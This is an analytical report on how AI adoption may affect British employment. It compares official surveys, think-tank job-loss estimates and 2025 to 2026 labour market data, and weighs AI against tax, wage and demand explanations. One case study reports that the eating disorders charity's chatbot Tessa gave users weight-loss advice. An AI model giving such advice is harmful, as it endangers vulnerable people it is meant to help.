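The ONS counts a firm as an AI user whether one manager drafts letters with a chatbot or AI handles all its orders. The average AI-using firm had about 1.4 kinds of AI technology in late 2023 and only about 1.6 in June 2026. In response to a newer question, 10 per cent of AI-using firms with at least ten staff said they used it extensively, which is about 3.5 per cent of all firms of that size.

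Firms can report extensive use of AI without integrating it into their systems, for example if all their staff use a standalone chatbot every day. A firm with one fully automated ordering system might not call its use extensive, even though its AI is integrated. The ONS does not yet measure integration directly, although it is considering new questions about agents. The share of firms using AI also understates the share of people who work for such firms, because large firms are more likely to use it.

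Free software was among the most common ways for firms to get AI in manufacturing, retail, hospitality, and administrative and support services. A free chatbot usually has no access to a firm's payroll or customer records, so it is closer to here-and-now AI. Administrative services are on this list even though office administration was the work IPPR considered most exposed.

AI use in the government's adoption survey looks very like phase 1. According to Ingham, firms mainly use simple tools, especially for generating text. Among those using or planning to use AI, 81 per cent named administration as an area of use and 71 per cent marketing. IPPR had placed both in the first wave, so it seems to have been right about where adoption would start. Half of the adopters reported higher productivity but described the increase as modest, and only 14 per cent of businesses considered AI tools highly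 or critically important to their operations.

More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues regularly used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. By comparison, integrated AI raises output per worker by 29.5 per cent in the earlier reconstruction of IPPR's worst case.

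Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. ONS found that 55 per cent of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education in May and June 2026. Some of that use is for study, and another survey that ONS cites puts use among British workers at about 36 per cent. Still, part of the gap between workers and firms probably comes from people using a chatbot on their own initiative, which IPPR called phase 0. Most firms that use AI say it has not changed the size of their workforce so far.

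### What slows adoption

Firms most often blame a lack of skills. In the government's survey, 67 per cent of adopters and 78 per cent of those planning to adopt cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could do for them. Among non-adopters, 65 per cent cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. The share of firms that said AI was not relevant to them fell from 51 to 38 per cent in a year.

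ONS found much lower figures for barriers, partly because it asked only what had prevented or delayed adoption in the past three months. Firms with 100 to 249 staff were the most likely to name a lack of expertise, at about 18 per cent. Cost held back 7 to 14 per cent of firms, depending on size, and 41 per cent of firms with at least ten staff reported no barrier. Regulation and employees' concerns came up less often. ONS has also found that better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI, so some problems that seem technological may come from weak management.

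Using AI only for simple tasks may also delay its use inside company systems. Drafting emails with a chatbot costs little and saves a little time. Before a firm benefits from connecting an agent to payroll and customer records, it must tidy the data, decide what the agent may do, and make someone responsible for its mistakes. A manager who has seen only small gains from drafting emails has little reason to start. In the government's survey, 64 per cent saw no immediate effect on costs, 24 per cent reported lower costs and 9 per cent reported higher ones.

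None of these barriers looks permanent. Agents that can use existing software should make integration cheaper, and 65 per cent of businesses using or planning to use AI expected to spend more on it.

### Klarna, IBM and the eating disorders helpline

*Transformed by AI* mentions three organisations that had already started giving work to AI. Their next steps were less dramatic in two cases and worse in the third.

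Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cited the assistant as an example of integrated AI. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, although many commentators took the change as proof that AI had failed, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. These are the company's own figures, and it had reason to impress investors, having listed its shares in New York that September. They suggest that AI can take over most routine enquiries while the remaining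 ones still need people.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg in May 2023 that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs. He said he could see AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of about 26,000 such jobs, or roughly 7,800, within five years. Two years later, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff, but that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. IBM announced job cuts in November 2025, then said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. IBM sells AI to other firms, so it has an interest in making the change look effective and painless, but its account of losses in one type of work and growth in others fits IPPR's central scenario better than the worst case.

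The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, told its helpline staff in March 2023 that it would close the service, shortly after they had voted to form a union. It planned to promote a chatbot called Tessa instead. At the end of May, days before the closure, the charity took Tessa offline because it had given users advice on losing weight, which can be dangerous for people with an eating disorder. Tessa's designers had built it as a prevention programme with scripted answers, and the company that ran it had later added generative AI. Under its rules, IPPR would not have counted most of the helpline's work as exposed tasks, but the charity still closed the helpline without a working replacement.

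## Other estimates for Britain, 2023 to 2026

Other published estimates of AI's effect on British jobs range from 60,000 jobs a year to two-thirds of all jobs. This range greatly overstates the disagreement about AI, because some estimates cover everyone whose work AI might change, while others cover only the people who would lose a job in a particular year.

### Counts of exposed work

The Department for Education's *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training* (2023) came out four months before IPPR's report. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI but gives no number of jobs. The department used the method of Edward Felten's team, which starts from ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and stamina. Gig workers recruited online rated how closely each use of AI relates to each ability, and the sum of the ten ratings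 is the ability's exposure, A. An occupation's score is an average over its abilities, weighted by the level of each ability it requires (L) and that ability's importance (I):

score = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

The department then standardised the scores, so they show only whether one occupation is more exposed than another. If AI became twice as good at everything, the ranking would stay the same. Management consultants come first and roofers are near the bottom. In the ranking for exposure to language models alone, market traders come fifth and the clergy thirteenth, presumably because both jobs involve a lot of talking and listening. The formula does not account for whether people would accept AI in these roles.

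The department came closest to a job count in a footnote, where it wrote that a consensus had begun to emerge that 10 to 30 per cent of British jobs were highly automatable over two decades. It called the net effect on employment unclear and added that researchers often assume new jobs will match the losses in the long run. It cited as an example a 2018 report by the accounting firm PwC, which predates ChatGPT. In a workforce of 33 million, 10 to 30 per cent is 3.3 to 9.9 million jobs. IPPR's worst case of 24 per cent falls inside that range, but only by coincidence, because the footnote is about jobs that machines could largely do, while IPPR estimated how many staff firms could do without once AI had sped up part of everyone's work.

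*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) is the International Monetary Fund (IMF) research behind the BBC headline that had annoyed Bell and Slaughter. It estimates that 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, and about 60 per cent in advanced economies. Like the Department for Education's estimates, it starts from Felten's approach, so the two sets of results are not independent. It adds a measure of *complementarity*, meaning how likely AI is to help the person in the job instead of replacing them. Complementarity depends on the social and physical setting of the work, including how serious a mistake would be. About half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies have low complementarity, and AI might harm the people in them.

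The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) gives the IMF's figures for Britain.

| | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| United States | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Advanced economies, average | 26% | 32% | 42% |

Britain is more exposed than the average rich country, but all of the difference is in jobs with high complementarity, which AI is more likely to help. Its share of low-complementarity jobs is exactly average. That share is still about 10.6 million jobs, more than IPPR's 7.9 million, though Cazzaniga and colleagues did not estimate how many would disappear. They assumed that industries stay the same size and occupations keep the same tasks, so they consider their exposure figures most relevant to the short and medium term. They also found that graduates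 in Britain and Brazil had moved fairly easily from jobs now at risk of displacement into jobs with high complementarity, while people without degrees had moved less.

IPPR's February 2025 figure, up to 70 per cent of tasks in computer-based jobs, also measures exposure. It is probably not based on new evidence, because IPPR again refers to 22,000 tasks and names the same three types of task as the most affected. In the 2024 results, integrated AI could speed up 70, 72 and 78 per cent of the tasks in those three types. The increase from 59 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent therefore seems to come from leaving out manual and social work. IPPR gave no date for the 70 per cent and did not convert it into jobs.

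### The Tony Blair Institute's four scenarios

The study most like IPPR's is the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024). Its researchers also had GPT-4 rate O*NET's tasks and applied the ratings to British jobs using the Labour Force Survey. They first fine-tuned GPT-4 on about 200 tasks so that its answers matched their own judgement and published evidence. They asked how much time AI could save on each task and what kind of tool it would take, from a free chatbot to a robot, rather than asking for a yes or no.

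The Tony Blair Institute found that AI could save up to 22.9 per cent of all working time in Britain. In the earlier reconstruction of IPPR's worst case, firms could do without 22.8 per cent of their staff. The match is partly luck, since the Tony Blair Institute included robots and IPPR did not. The two studies are also not independent, because they put similar questions to the same model. Still, both think tanks started with almost the same amount of saved time, but IPPR published a headline of 8 million jobs and the Tony Blair Institute's best guess was 1.5 million.

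The difference comes from the Tony Blair Institute's further assumptions. It counted job losses only in the private sector, where the time saved equals the work of about 6 million people. In the scenario it considers most likely, firms use a quarter of that time to cut staff and the rest to produce more. It also assumed that adoption takes decades, with 10 per cent of firms using AI effectively by the early 2030s and 90 per cent by 2050. Finally, it assumed that new kinds of work appear a few years after AI removes the old ones.

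| Scenario | Jobs displaced | Peak losses in a year | Delay before new work appears | Peak rise in unemployment | GDP gain by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind (most likely) | 1.5 million | 100,000 | 5 years | 340,000 | 11% |
| Jet stream (fast, with many new jobs) | 1.5 million | 137,000 | 3 years | 290,000 | 14% |
| Whirlwind (fast, with new jobs late) | 3 million | 274,000 | 10 years | 1.5 million | 14% |
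| Breeze (slow and disappointing) | 800,000 | 60,000 | 10 years | 400,000 | 5% |

The institute's summary gives a range of 1 to 3 million, which leaves out the lowest scenario. The whirlwind scenario has the highest job losses of the four, and none of the others has stronger growth. None of IPPR's scenarios has that combination.

The Tony Blair Institute's estimate depends most on the share of saved time that firms turn into job cuts. The institute assumed a quarter, based on thin evidence from other studies of AI and from how firms have cut staff in recessions. In a recession, firms often keep people they expect to need again when customers return. A firm whose software has permanently taken over part of the work doesn't have that reason to keep staff, so a quarter may be too low.

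The slow timetable is also open to doubt. The researchers excluded AI that can adapt to any task as a person can, because they thought it was probably decades away. They cited forecasters who gave it a 12 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons since then weakens that reasoning. Adoption in firms is harder to compare. About 3.5 per cent of British firms with at least ten staff reported extensive use of AI in June 2026, which is consistent with 10 per cent by the early 2030s and may be ahead of that pace.

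### NFER's projection to 2035

The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), a charity, led a five-year programme on the jobs and skills Britain will need in 2035. Its researchers projected employment in each occupation, rather than rating tasks, using past trends and scenarios about technology, health and education. They then compared the projections with what happened.

In October 2022, NFER's *The Skills Imperative 2035* projected that new technology would displace around 2 million jobs, and that there would be 2.6 million new jobs by 2035. The programme's final report, by Bocock, Scott and Hillary (2025), puts job losses at 1 to 3 million between 2021 and 2035, all in shrinking occupations such as administration, sales and machine operation.

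The lower figure is roughly the original projection. For the upper one, Bocock and colleagues assumed that employment in low- and mid-skilled occupations would keep falling three times as fast as expected, as it had between 2021 and 2024. They stress that this is "far from guaranteed". The pandemic had changed what people bought and where they worked, and some occupations may have shrunk because employers could not find staff. For example, pay in the skilled trades rose a little faster than expected, which suggests a shortage of workers more than a lack of demand for them.

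AI can explain only a small part of the fall over those three years, because only about 12 per cent of firms used it in September 2023. Yet NFER, like IPPR, made a stronger claim in its press release than in its research. *Up to three million UK jobs at risk over the next decade* (2025), the press release for the final report, attributes the possible losses "largely" to AI and automation. That might prove true by 2035 if AI replaces the pandemic as a cause of decline, but the faster pace behind the 3 million figure is not evidence for it.

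Bocock and colleagues expect total employment to rise by about 2.3 million, or 7 per cent. They project that five shrinking groups of occupations will lose 1.4 million jobs and four growing groups will gain 3.6 million. More than half of the gain is in professional occupations. If losses reached 3 million and gains stayed the same, employment would still grow by about 600,000.

This growth doesn't show what would happen to the people in the shrinking occupations. Most of them lack the qualifications for professional work, and Bocock and colleagues find fewer and fewer growing occupations that require no qualifications. They had hoped care work would be one, but it has grown much more slowly than they projected. They therefore think mass displacement is "a realistic possibility" this time, even though total employment is rising.

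### The estimates compared

| Source | Figure | What it counts | By when | Method | Do displaced people find work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education, 2023 | No total | Relative exposure of occupations | No date | Abilities matched to uses of AI | Not estimated |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024 | 60% of jobs in advanced economies | Exposed jobs | Short to medium term | Abilities, plus complementarity | Not part of the figure |
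| IPPR, March 2024 | 7.9 million | Displaced jobs, worst case | No date | GPT-4's task ratings, with fixed demand | No |
| Tony Blair Institute, 2024 | 0.8 to 3 million | Displaced private-sector jobs | Gradually, over decades | GPT-4's task ratings, with four scenarios | Yes, after a delay of 3 to 10 years |
| IPPR, February 2025 | Up to 70% | Exposed tasks in computer-based jobs | No date | Analysis of 22,000 tasks | Not estimated |
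| Bocock and colleagues, 2025 | 1 to 3 million | Fewer jobs in shrinking occupations, from all causes | 2021 to 2035 | Employment trends | Total jobs grow, but many people may struggle to move |
| UK government, 2026 | No job-loss figure | Evidence on AI and jobs | No date | Review of research | Listed as unknown |

The office with four personal assistants shows how these figures can differ so much without any disagreement about AI. AI frees enough time for three assistants to do the work of four. The IMF's method counts all four jobs if the occupation is exposed. IPPR's worst case counts one job as lost. On the Tony Blair Institute's main assumption, one in four such offices cuts a job and the others find more for the assistants to do. The institute's unemployment figure includes the person who lost the job only until they find another. In NFER's projection, the office has one fewer job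 even if the fourth assistant retired and nobody replaced them.

The same steps reduce IPPR's 7.9 million without assuming that AI is any less capable. If firms use only a quarter of the saved time to cut staff, the loss falls to about 2 million jobs. Spread evenly over 25 years, that is 79,000 jobs a year, compared with the Tony Blair Institute's average of 450,000 redundancies a year for the previous decade. If everyone who loses a job finds another after five years, about 395,000 people would be out of work because of AI at any one time, adding a little over one percentage point to the unemployment rate.

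These smaller numbers depend heavily on AI spreading slowly. If the same 2 million job losses came within five years, there would be 395,000 a year, nearly doubling the usual number of redundancies. Under the five-year assumption, nobody would have had time to find new work, so all 2 million would be unemployed at the end.

Job losses would also be concentrated in certain occupations, which national averages do not show. The Tony Blair Institute found that AI could save 46 per cent of the time in administrative occupations, twice the average for the whole workforce. NFER counts 3.6 million administrative and secretarial jobs. If firms cut jobs in proportion to a quarter of the time saved, about 410,000 of those jobs would go. NFER's original projection, which used a completely different method, was that the group would shrink by about half a million jobs by 2035. The dates differ and NFER's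 figure includes causes other than AI, but a loss of this size seems more plausible than either think tank's national total.

Net figures are harder to compare, because much of NFER's projected growth of 2.3 million reflects trends other than AI, such as demand for health and care. Finding AI's net effect would require comparing this projection with one for a Britain without AI, which NFER did not do.

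The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* projects that 3.9 million people could be working directly with AI by 2035, up from 158,000 in 2024. That is more than all the job growth NFER expects, so most of these would probably be existing jobs that had come to involve AI. These jobs should not be subtracted from IPPR's 7.9 million.

### The government's assessment of January 2026

On 28 January 2026, the UK government published its assessment of what AI can do and how it might affect British jobs. It had set up an AI and Future of Work Unit partly to fill gaps in the evidence. None of the assessment's 21 footnotes cites IPPR, the Tony Blair Institute or NFER. The government used the IMF's exposure figures instead and did not estimate job losses.

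It concluded that AI was improving rapidly in coding, cybersecurity and research, but that nobody could be sure the same would happen in other kinds of work. Part of its evidence was METR's time horizon, which was then doubling about every seven months. It also cited GDPval, a test with over 1,300 tasks based on the real work of experienced professionals. The tasks took experts seven hours on average, and judges rated the best model's work at least as good as an expert's in nearly half of cases. The government pointed out that these tasks were self-contained and precisely specified, unlike much real work. It also cited evidence that people use agents to automate work more often than they use chatbots to do so, which is a reason to expect more displacement as agents spread.

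The government repeated the IMF's estimate that AI could perform or enhance some tasks in the occupations of around 70 per cent of British workers. But it warned that researchers had not extensively checked exposure indices against what later happened to jobs, and called the indices "indicative rather than precise". The same warning applies to IPPR's figure of 59 per cent.

The government then reviewed experiments on how much AI speeds up particular kinds of work.

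| Type of work | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| Writing | 59% |
| Software development | 56% |
| IT support | 44% |
| Legal work | 34% |
| Consulting | 25% |
| Commercial and research IT support | 20% |

Only writing and software development pass IPPR's 50 per cent threshold, although the studies measured time in different ways and predate the newer reasoning models and agents. In another experiment, individuals with AI produced solutions as good as those of two-person teams without it. This result is closer to IPPR's worst case than a gain in speed is, because it compares one person with two. However, the experiment tested one kind of task in one setting.

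The government was not convinced that such gains would reach whole firms or the economy. Firms need time to experiment, train staff and reorganise, and productivity may dip while they do. In a government survey, 56 per cent of firms that used AI reported higher productivity, mostly by up to 20 per cent, but these were the firms' own guesses. The government also cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over a decade, which compounds to a gain of about 4 to 13 per cent. IPPR's best case, a GDP gain of 13.4 per cent, is just above the top of that range.

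The assessment's review of hiring, its most relevant part for job losses, found mixed evidence. One British study found that job postings fell by 3.9 per cent for each standard deviation of additional AI exposure. The fall became clear about seven months after ChatGPT's release and was concentrated in well-paid occupations, but postings returned to their original level after around 20 months. The consultancy McKinsey found that British job adverts fell by 38 per cent in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025, compared with 21 per cent in less exposed ones. A study of American payroll data found that employment fell by 13 per cent among early-career workers in highly exposed occupations.

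By contrast, the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was not changing faster than in earlier technological transitions. A Danish study using detailed records on individual workers found no measurable effect on pay or hours, even among people who used AI intensively every day. The government noted that hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

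The government concluded that hiring seemed to be falling faster in exposed occupations, but that the evidence did not yet establish AI as the cause, for two reasons. First, exposure measures whether AI could do the work, not whether an employer has started using it. Second, exposed occupations are common in finance, technology and professional services, which are sensitive to interest rates, and rates began rising months before ChatGPT came out. The Danish study looked at actual use, so it avoids the first problem and is stronger evidence than a comparison of job adverts. But it covers an early period in another country, so it cannot rule out later effects in Britain.

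This caution was reasonable in January, but two of the assessment's inputs were soon out of date. The government wrote that only around one in five firms used AI or planned to. By June 2026, about 35 per cent of firms with at least ten staff were using it. METR's doubling time had fallen from seven months to about 3.6 by November. Both changes make a slow timetable like the Tony Blair Institute's harder to assume, though neither proves that AI is destroying jobs.

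The government also said it did not yet know whether AI adoption was causing changes in employment or pay, or which occupations and groups faced the greatest risk. It could not yet measure how many new jobs might offset the losses, how quickly people could move into them, or how the tasks within occupations were changing. IPPR had made assumptions about most of these unknowns.

The government plans to replace such assumptions with measurements by tracking AI's capabilities, its adoption by firms, job adverts in exposed occupations and the creation of new roles. It also wants to compare outcomes for early-career and experienced workers. The unit intends to publish updates, subject to agreement across government on how to monitor these changes.

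## 2025 and 2026: what happened to hiring and employment in Britain

British employers hired fewer people in 2025 and 2026 but did not start laying off large numbers. AI probably accounts for some of the weak hiring, but higher employment taxes, a higher minimum wage and the aftermath of the 2022 and 2023 staff shortages seem to account for more of it.

### The latest official figures

ONS figures published in November 2026 showed that unemployment fell, but vacancies dropped to their lowest level since 2014 outside the pandemic, as EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026) reports. In the table below, the employment rate comes from Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, and the number of young people not in education, employment or training (NEET) from EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026).

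| Measure | Period in 2026 | Figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate, ages 16 to 64 | July to September | 75.4% | Up from 75.1% a year earlier |
| Unemployment rate | July to September | 4.6% | Down from 4.7% in June to August |
| Vacancies | August to October | 690,000 | Down 22,000 from May to July |
| Employees on payrolls | October | 30.2 million | Down 34,000 in a month |
| Young people who are NEET | July to September | 959,000 (12.7%) | Up 17,000 in a year |

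The October payroll figure is provisional and can be revised a lot. In September, ONS (2026) estimated that there were 145,000 fewer employees in August than a year earlier. A month later, ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) revised that fall to 111,000. The revision of 34,000 is as large as the whole drop reported for October.

The fall in unemployment also calls for some caution. The rate was still 4.9 per cent in May to July. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in November, attributes part of the later fall to a very sharp drop in a single month's estimate, and notes that monthly estimates have been volatile.

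Young people have fared worse than these averages. Student Times' *Youth Unemployment Rises Across UK as Job Market Tightens for Young People* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 15.8 per cent for people aged 16 to 24 in the three months to February 2026, up from 14.6 per cent a year before. The number unemployed rose by 70,000 to 713,000. Soon afterwards, FE News (2026) reported a rise to 14.7 per cent, the highest in more than a decade. Since this is below 15.8 per cent, the two figures probably cover different age groups. Youth unemployment then fell in the quarter to September, according to *Unemployment Levels Creep Up Again While Private Sector Wage Growth Falls*, a summary on the website of the recruitment company Pertemps.

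The NEET figure is a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Many of the young people it counts are not looking for work, and Vigar reports that three in four do not receive the unemployment-related benefits that give access to most of the available help. The figure also excludes people such as a graduate who wanted a job in marketing but took one in a pub.

### Why the survey and the payroll data disagree

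Payroll data and official statistics differ on whether UK employment is rising, so anyone looking for an effect of AI on total employment has to choose between them. In August 2026, economists at the London School of Economics pointed out that payroll data showed 133,000 fewer people in work, while official statistics showed 377,000 more. The gap of 510,000 is almost as large as the 545,000 jobs lost in IPPR's central scenario for here-and-now AI.

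Part of a gap like this can arise because payroll data, which come from employers' tax returns, leave out the self-employed, while the LFS includes them. But the two sources still disagree when both count only employees. ONS published three employee-only counts in September 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll data, May to July | Employees in the tax records | Down 84,000 |
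| LFS, May to July | Employees in a survey of households | Up 111,000 |
| Workforce jobs, June | Employee jobs, mostly from surveys of businesses | Up 46,000 |

The main cause is that the LFS has improved. Too few people had been answering it, and people in work were especially likely to be missing. Since January 2024, ONS has improved how it samples and collects answers, and from March 2025 it put more interviewers on the survey. The survey then reached more people with jobs, so measured employment rose even where nobody had been hired, and the survey's count of employees rose to 29.8 million, close to the payroll count of 30.2 million.

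This makes the LFS more reliable for the level of employment but, for a while, less reliable for changes in it. The ONS considers payroll data the best measure of the number of employees. It also warns that the workforce jobs series can lag behind, and that yearly corrections have lowered it in recent years. The LFS is still the only source for unemployment and the number of people who are neither working nor looking for work.

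The number of employees has probably fallen by about 100,000 in a year, or 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) reports a rise of 155,000 in employment for July to September, but it also reports the ONS's warning about survey changes, so the rise is weak evidence of a recovery.

Payroll data exclude the self-employed, so they don't capture the lost work when a company stops commissioning a freelance translator. Authors, writers and translators were among the occupations IPPR found most exposed to AI, and many of them are freelance. The number of self-employed jobs fell by 43,000 in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 10,000 over the year, which is too erratic to show whether AI is reducing freelance work.

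### What employers report about AI

The best British evidence on total employment comes from the Decision Maker Panel, a survey of chief financial officers at small, medium and large businesses. According to the Bank of England, they collectively report that AI has had close to zero effect on employment so far. The Bank adds that several recent academic studies have found no clear effect on total employment either.

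A total of zero can include job losses and gains that cancel out, as when one firm cuts two bookkeepers and another hires two software engineers. Finance chiefs also report only on their own firms. If an agency loses clients to a competitor that uses AI, its finance chief will probably attribute any job cuts to the lost clients rather than AI.

Businesses that speak to the Bank's regional agents say AI has made them less likely to hire or to replace people who leave, but not much more likely to dismiss anyone. These businesses are not a random sample, so their accounts can't be used to estimate the number of jobs affected, but they suggest that the first losses would come mainly from posts left unfilled.

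Productivity gives a rough ceiling on how many jobs AI could have removed. Firms in the panel estimate that AI has raised their productivity by around 0.5 per cent over the past three years. If firms had used all of that gain to employ fewer people and none of it to produce more, the loss across 33 million people in work would be about 165,000 jobs. The real number should be smaller, since some of the gain surely went into output. The ceiling depends on the firms' own guesses about productivity. It is also smaller than the gap between the LFS and the payroll data, so a national employment total could not reveal an effect of this size.

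On average, firms expect AI to add about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next three years, roughly five times the pace they report for the past three. They expect half of this to come from slower growth in employment and half from faster growth in output. Their forecast is well above the 1.4 per cent gain over three years that executives in four countries expected in Yotzov and colleagues' survey.

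If the firms' expectation held for the whole workforce, there would be about 450,000 fewer jobs after three years than without AI, or about 150,000 a year. Employment could still grow over that period, because the firms are forecasting slower growth rather than job losses. Their even split between jobs and output falls between the extremes in IPPR's model.

The evidence on entry-level work is more worrying. In a Work Foundation survey of 1,001 businesses, published in August 2026, 36 per cent had cut entry-level roles. This fits what the Bank's agents hear, because a firm that stops replacing leavers usually does so in junior roles. However, the figure is a share of firms, not of roles, so a shop that did without one Saturday assistant counts as much as a bank that halved its graduate intake. Employers also had several reasons other than AI to cut junior posts in the same period.

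### What workers report

IPPR asked workers in May 2026, and one in 25 said they had lost their job because of AI. That share of 33 million people would be about 1.3 million, which is close to the 1.5 million job losses in IPPR's worst case for here-and-now AI and far above anything employers report.

People could have answered both kinds of survey honestly. Somebody may have lost a job to AI and found another, or may count a freelance contract as a job. But workers often do not know why an employer let them go, and some may have blamed AI because newspapers did. A few people in a hundred also tick the wrong box, misread the question or answer as a joke, and when the true share is near zero, nearly all such errors raise the measured share. A result of 4 per cent could therefore reflect a much smaller number of real losses.

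The payroll data make 1.3 million recent and lasting job losses very hard to believe, because the number of employees fell by about a tenth of that in the latest year. If both figures are right, most of the people who lost jobs must have found new ones quickly, which is the opposite of IPPR's full-displacement scenario.

### Employer taxes and the minimum wage

In April 2025 the government raised the rate of employers' National Insurance contributions, a tax on wages, from 13.8 to 15 per cent. Employers also began to pay it on earnings above £5,000 a year instead of £9,100, which made the rise much steeper for part-time jobs.

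| Annual pay | Employer's tax before | Employer's tax after | Increase as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9,100 | None | £615 | 6.8% |
| £31,000 | £3,022 | £3,900 | 2.8% |

The minimum wage went up in the same month, and the rate for 18- to 20-year-olds rose by 16 per cent. Together, the two changes raised the cost of employing a young part-time shop worker far more than that of employing an experienced accountant. IPPR scores the accountant's job as more exposed to AI than the shop worker's, so comparing the two jobs makes it possible to distinguish the effect of AI from that of higher employment costs.

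Jobs were lost mostly in the sectors where costs rose. Vigar reports that retail and hospitality lost 140,000 jobs in a year. That is more than the total fall of 111,000 in payroll employees over the year to August, so employment in the rest of the economy seems to have been flat or slightly up. The two figures may come from slightly different sources and months, and the rest of the economy includes the public sector, which grew by 33,000 in the year to June. Even so, waiting at tables and stacking shelves are among the jobs that generative AI is least able to do.

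Vacancies show a similar pattern. They have fallen mainly at smaller firms, which tell ONS that higher labour costs may be stopping them from recruiting. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so if AI were the main cause, vacancies should have fallen most there. A tax allowance spared many of the smallest employers the NICs rise, but they still had to pay the higher minimum wage.

The Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025) reports that some firms said they had cut staff because of the minimum wage, and a larger share because of National Insurance contributions (NICs). Employment growth held steady at around 2.1 per cent in the three months to November 2025 among firms that had not cut staff over NICs, but weakened sharply among those that had.

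That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sorts firms by the outcome. Firms that say they cut staff will have lower employment growth whatever the true reason, and a finance chief might find a tax rise easier to blame than poor sales. The steady 2.1 per cent growth at the other firms is more informative, because it should have slowed too if AI had been holding back hiring everywhere.

### Weak demand, interest rates and spare staff

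In February 2026, high interest rates looked like enough to explain weak hiring in Britain, because they make firms and households spend less, which reduces hiring in most industries at once. According to The Star's *Bank of England risks job market to tame inflation* (2026), the Bank then expected unemployment to keep rising for a while, and said most of the increase was coming from a lack of hiring rather than from layoffs.

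Demand then recovered, but hiring did not. The economy grew by 0.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and was expected to grow by 0.7 per cent in the third, both well above the Bank of England's forecasts. The Bank's measure of underlying employment growth improved only slightly, to 0.2 per cent, and vacancies kept falling. Weak demand can't easily explain why firms with growing sales recruit so little.

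The Bank estimates that new AI-related activity, such as building software and running data centres, accounts for just under a fifth of economic growth since the start of 2026. This is spending on making and installing AI, and it creates some jobs. It also explains part of the mismatch between output and hiring, because a fast-growing software company needs fewer extra people than a fast-growing restaurant chain.

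The Bank's preferred explanation for most of the mismatch is that firms had spare staff. In 2022 and 2023 recruitment was so difficult that many employers held on to more people than they needed. From early 2024 they let staff numbers fall by hiring less. As sales picked up, the remaining staff had more to do, so output per worker rose by about 1.5 per cent a year, compared with the 1 per cent the Bank treats as normal.

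The effects of AI are hard to tell apart from those of firms having spare staff, because in both cases firms hire less, dismiss few people and produce more per worker. The Bank favours the spare-staff explanation because the change has spread widely across industries. AI should raise productivity first in the industries that use it most, and so widen the differences between industries, but those differences are no larger than before the pandemic. Productivity growth has picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants as well as in information and communication, where it is still no higher than its pre-pandemic average.

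The firms estimate that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024. This is roughly a tenth of total productivity growth, or between a fifth and two-fifths of the growth above the normal rate.

### What would separate AI from the other causes

The explanations make different predictions about which jobs suffer and about what happens next.

| Explanation | Where hiring should fall most | What should happen later |
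|---|---|---|
| NICs and the minimum wage | Low-paid, young and part-time workers | The effect fades once firms have adjusted |
| Weak demand and interest rates | Most industries, especially those that depend on borrowing | Hiring recovers when spending does |
| Spare staff from 2022 and 2023 | Firms that had struggled to recruit | The effect ends when no spare staff remain |
| AI | Desk jobs at firms that use AI | The effect grows as more firms use AI more deeply |

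Some of these explanations can already be partly tested. The Bank of England thinks the effect of the NICs rise on hiring is wearing off, helped by a smaller minimum wage increase in April 2026, and that this is one reason the labour market has steadied. Some businesses in contact with the Bank's agents say they have cut their headcount as far as they can. If both causes are fading, hiring should pick up in 2027 in any firm whose sales are growing. If office jobs stayed weak while jobs in shops and restaurants recovered, that would be strong evidence for the AI explanation.

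The Bank of England raised interest rates to 4 per cent in November 2026 because of rising energy prices, and expects economic growth to slow in 2027. If finance, technology and professional services then stop hiring, the test will not clearly show whether AI or interest rates are the cause. The UK government had the same difficulty with earlier job adverts.

A better comparison would track the hiring of junior and senior staff at two firms in the same industry, one that adopted AI and one that did not, starting before the adoption. Both firms would face the same taxes and interest rates, but adopters tend to be better managed and may be growing for other reasons, which would hide some of AI's effect. The ONS is building a dataset that links workers to their employers over time, and plans to publish in late 2026 its first experimental figures on people moving into and out of payroll jobs.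 Those figures would show directly whether employment is changing because fewer people are starting jobs or because more are leaving them. To draw any conclusions about AI, researchers would also need to know which employers use it and what work each person does.

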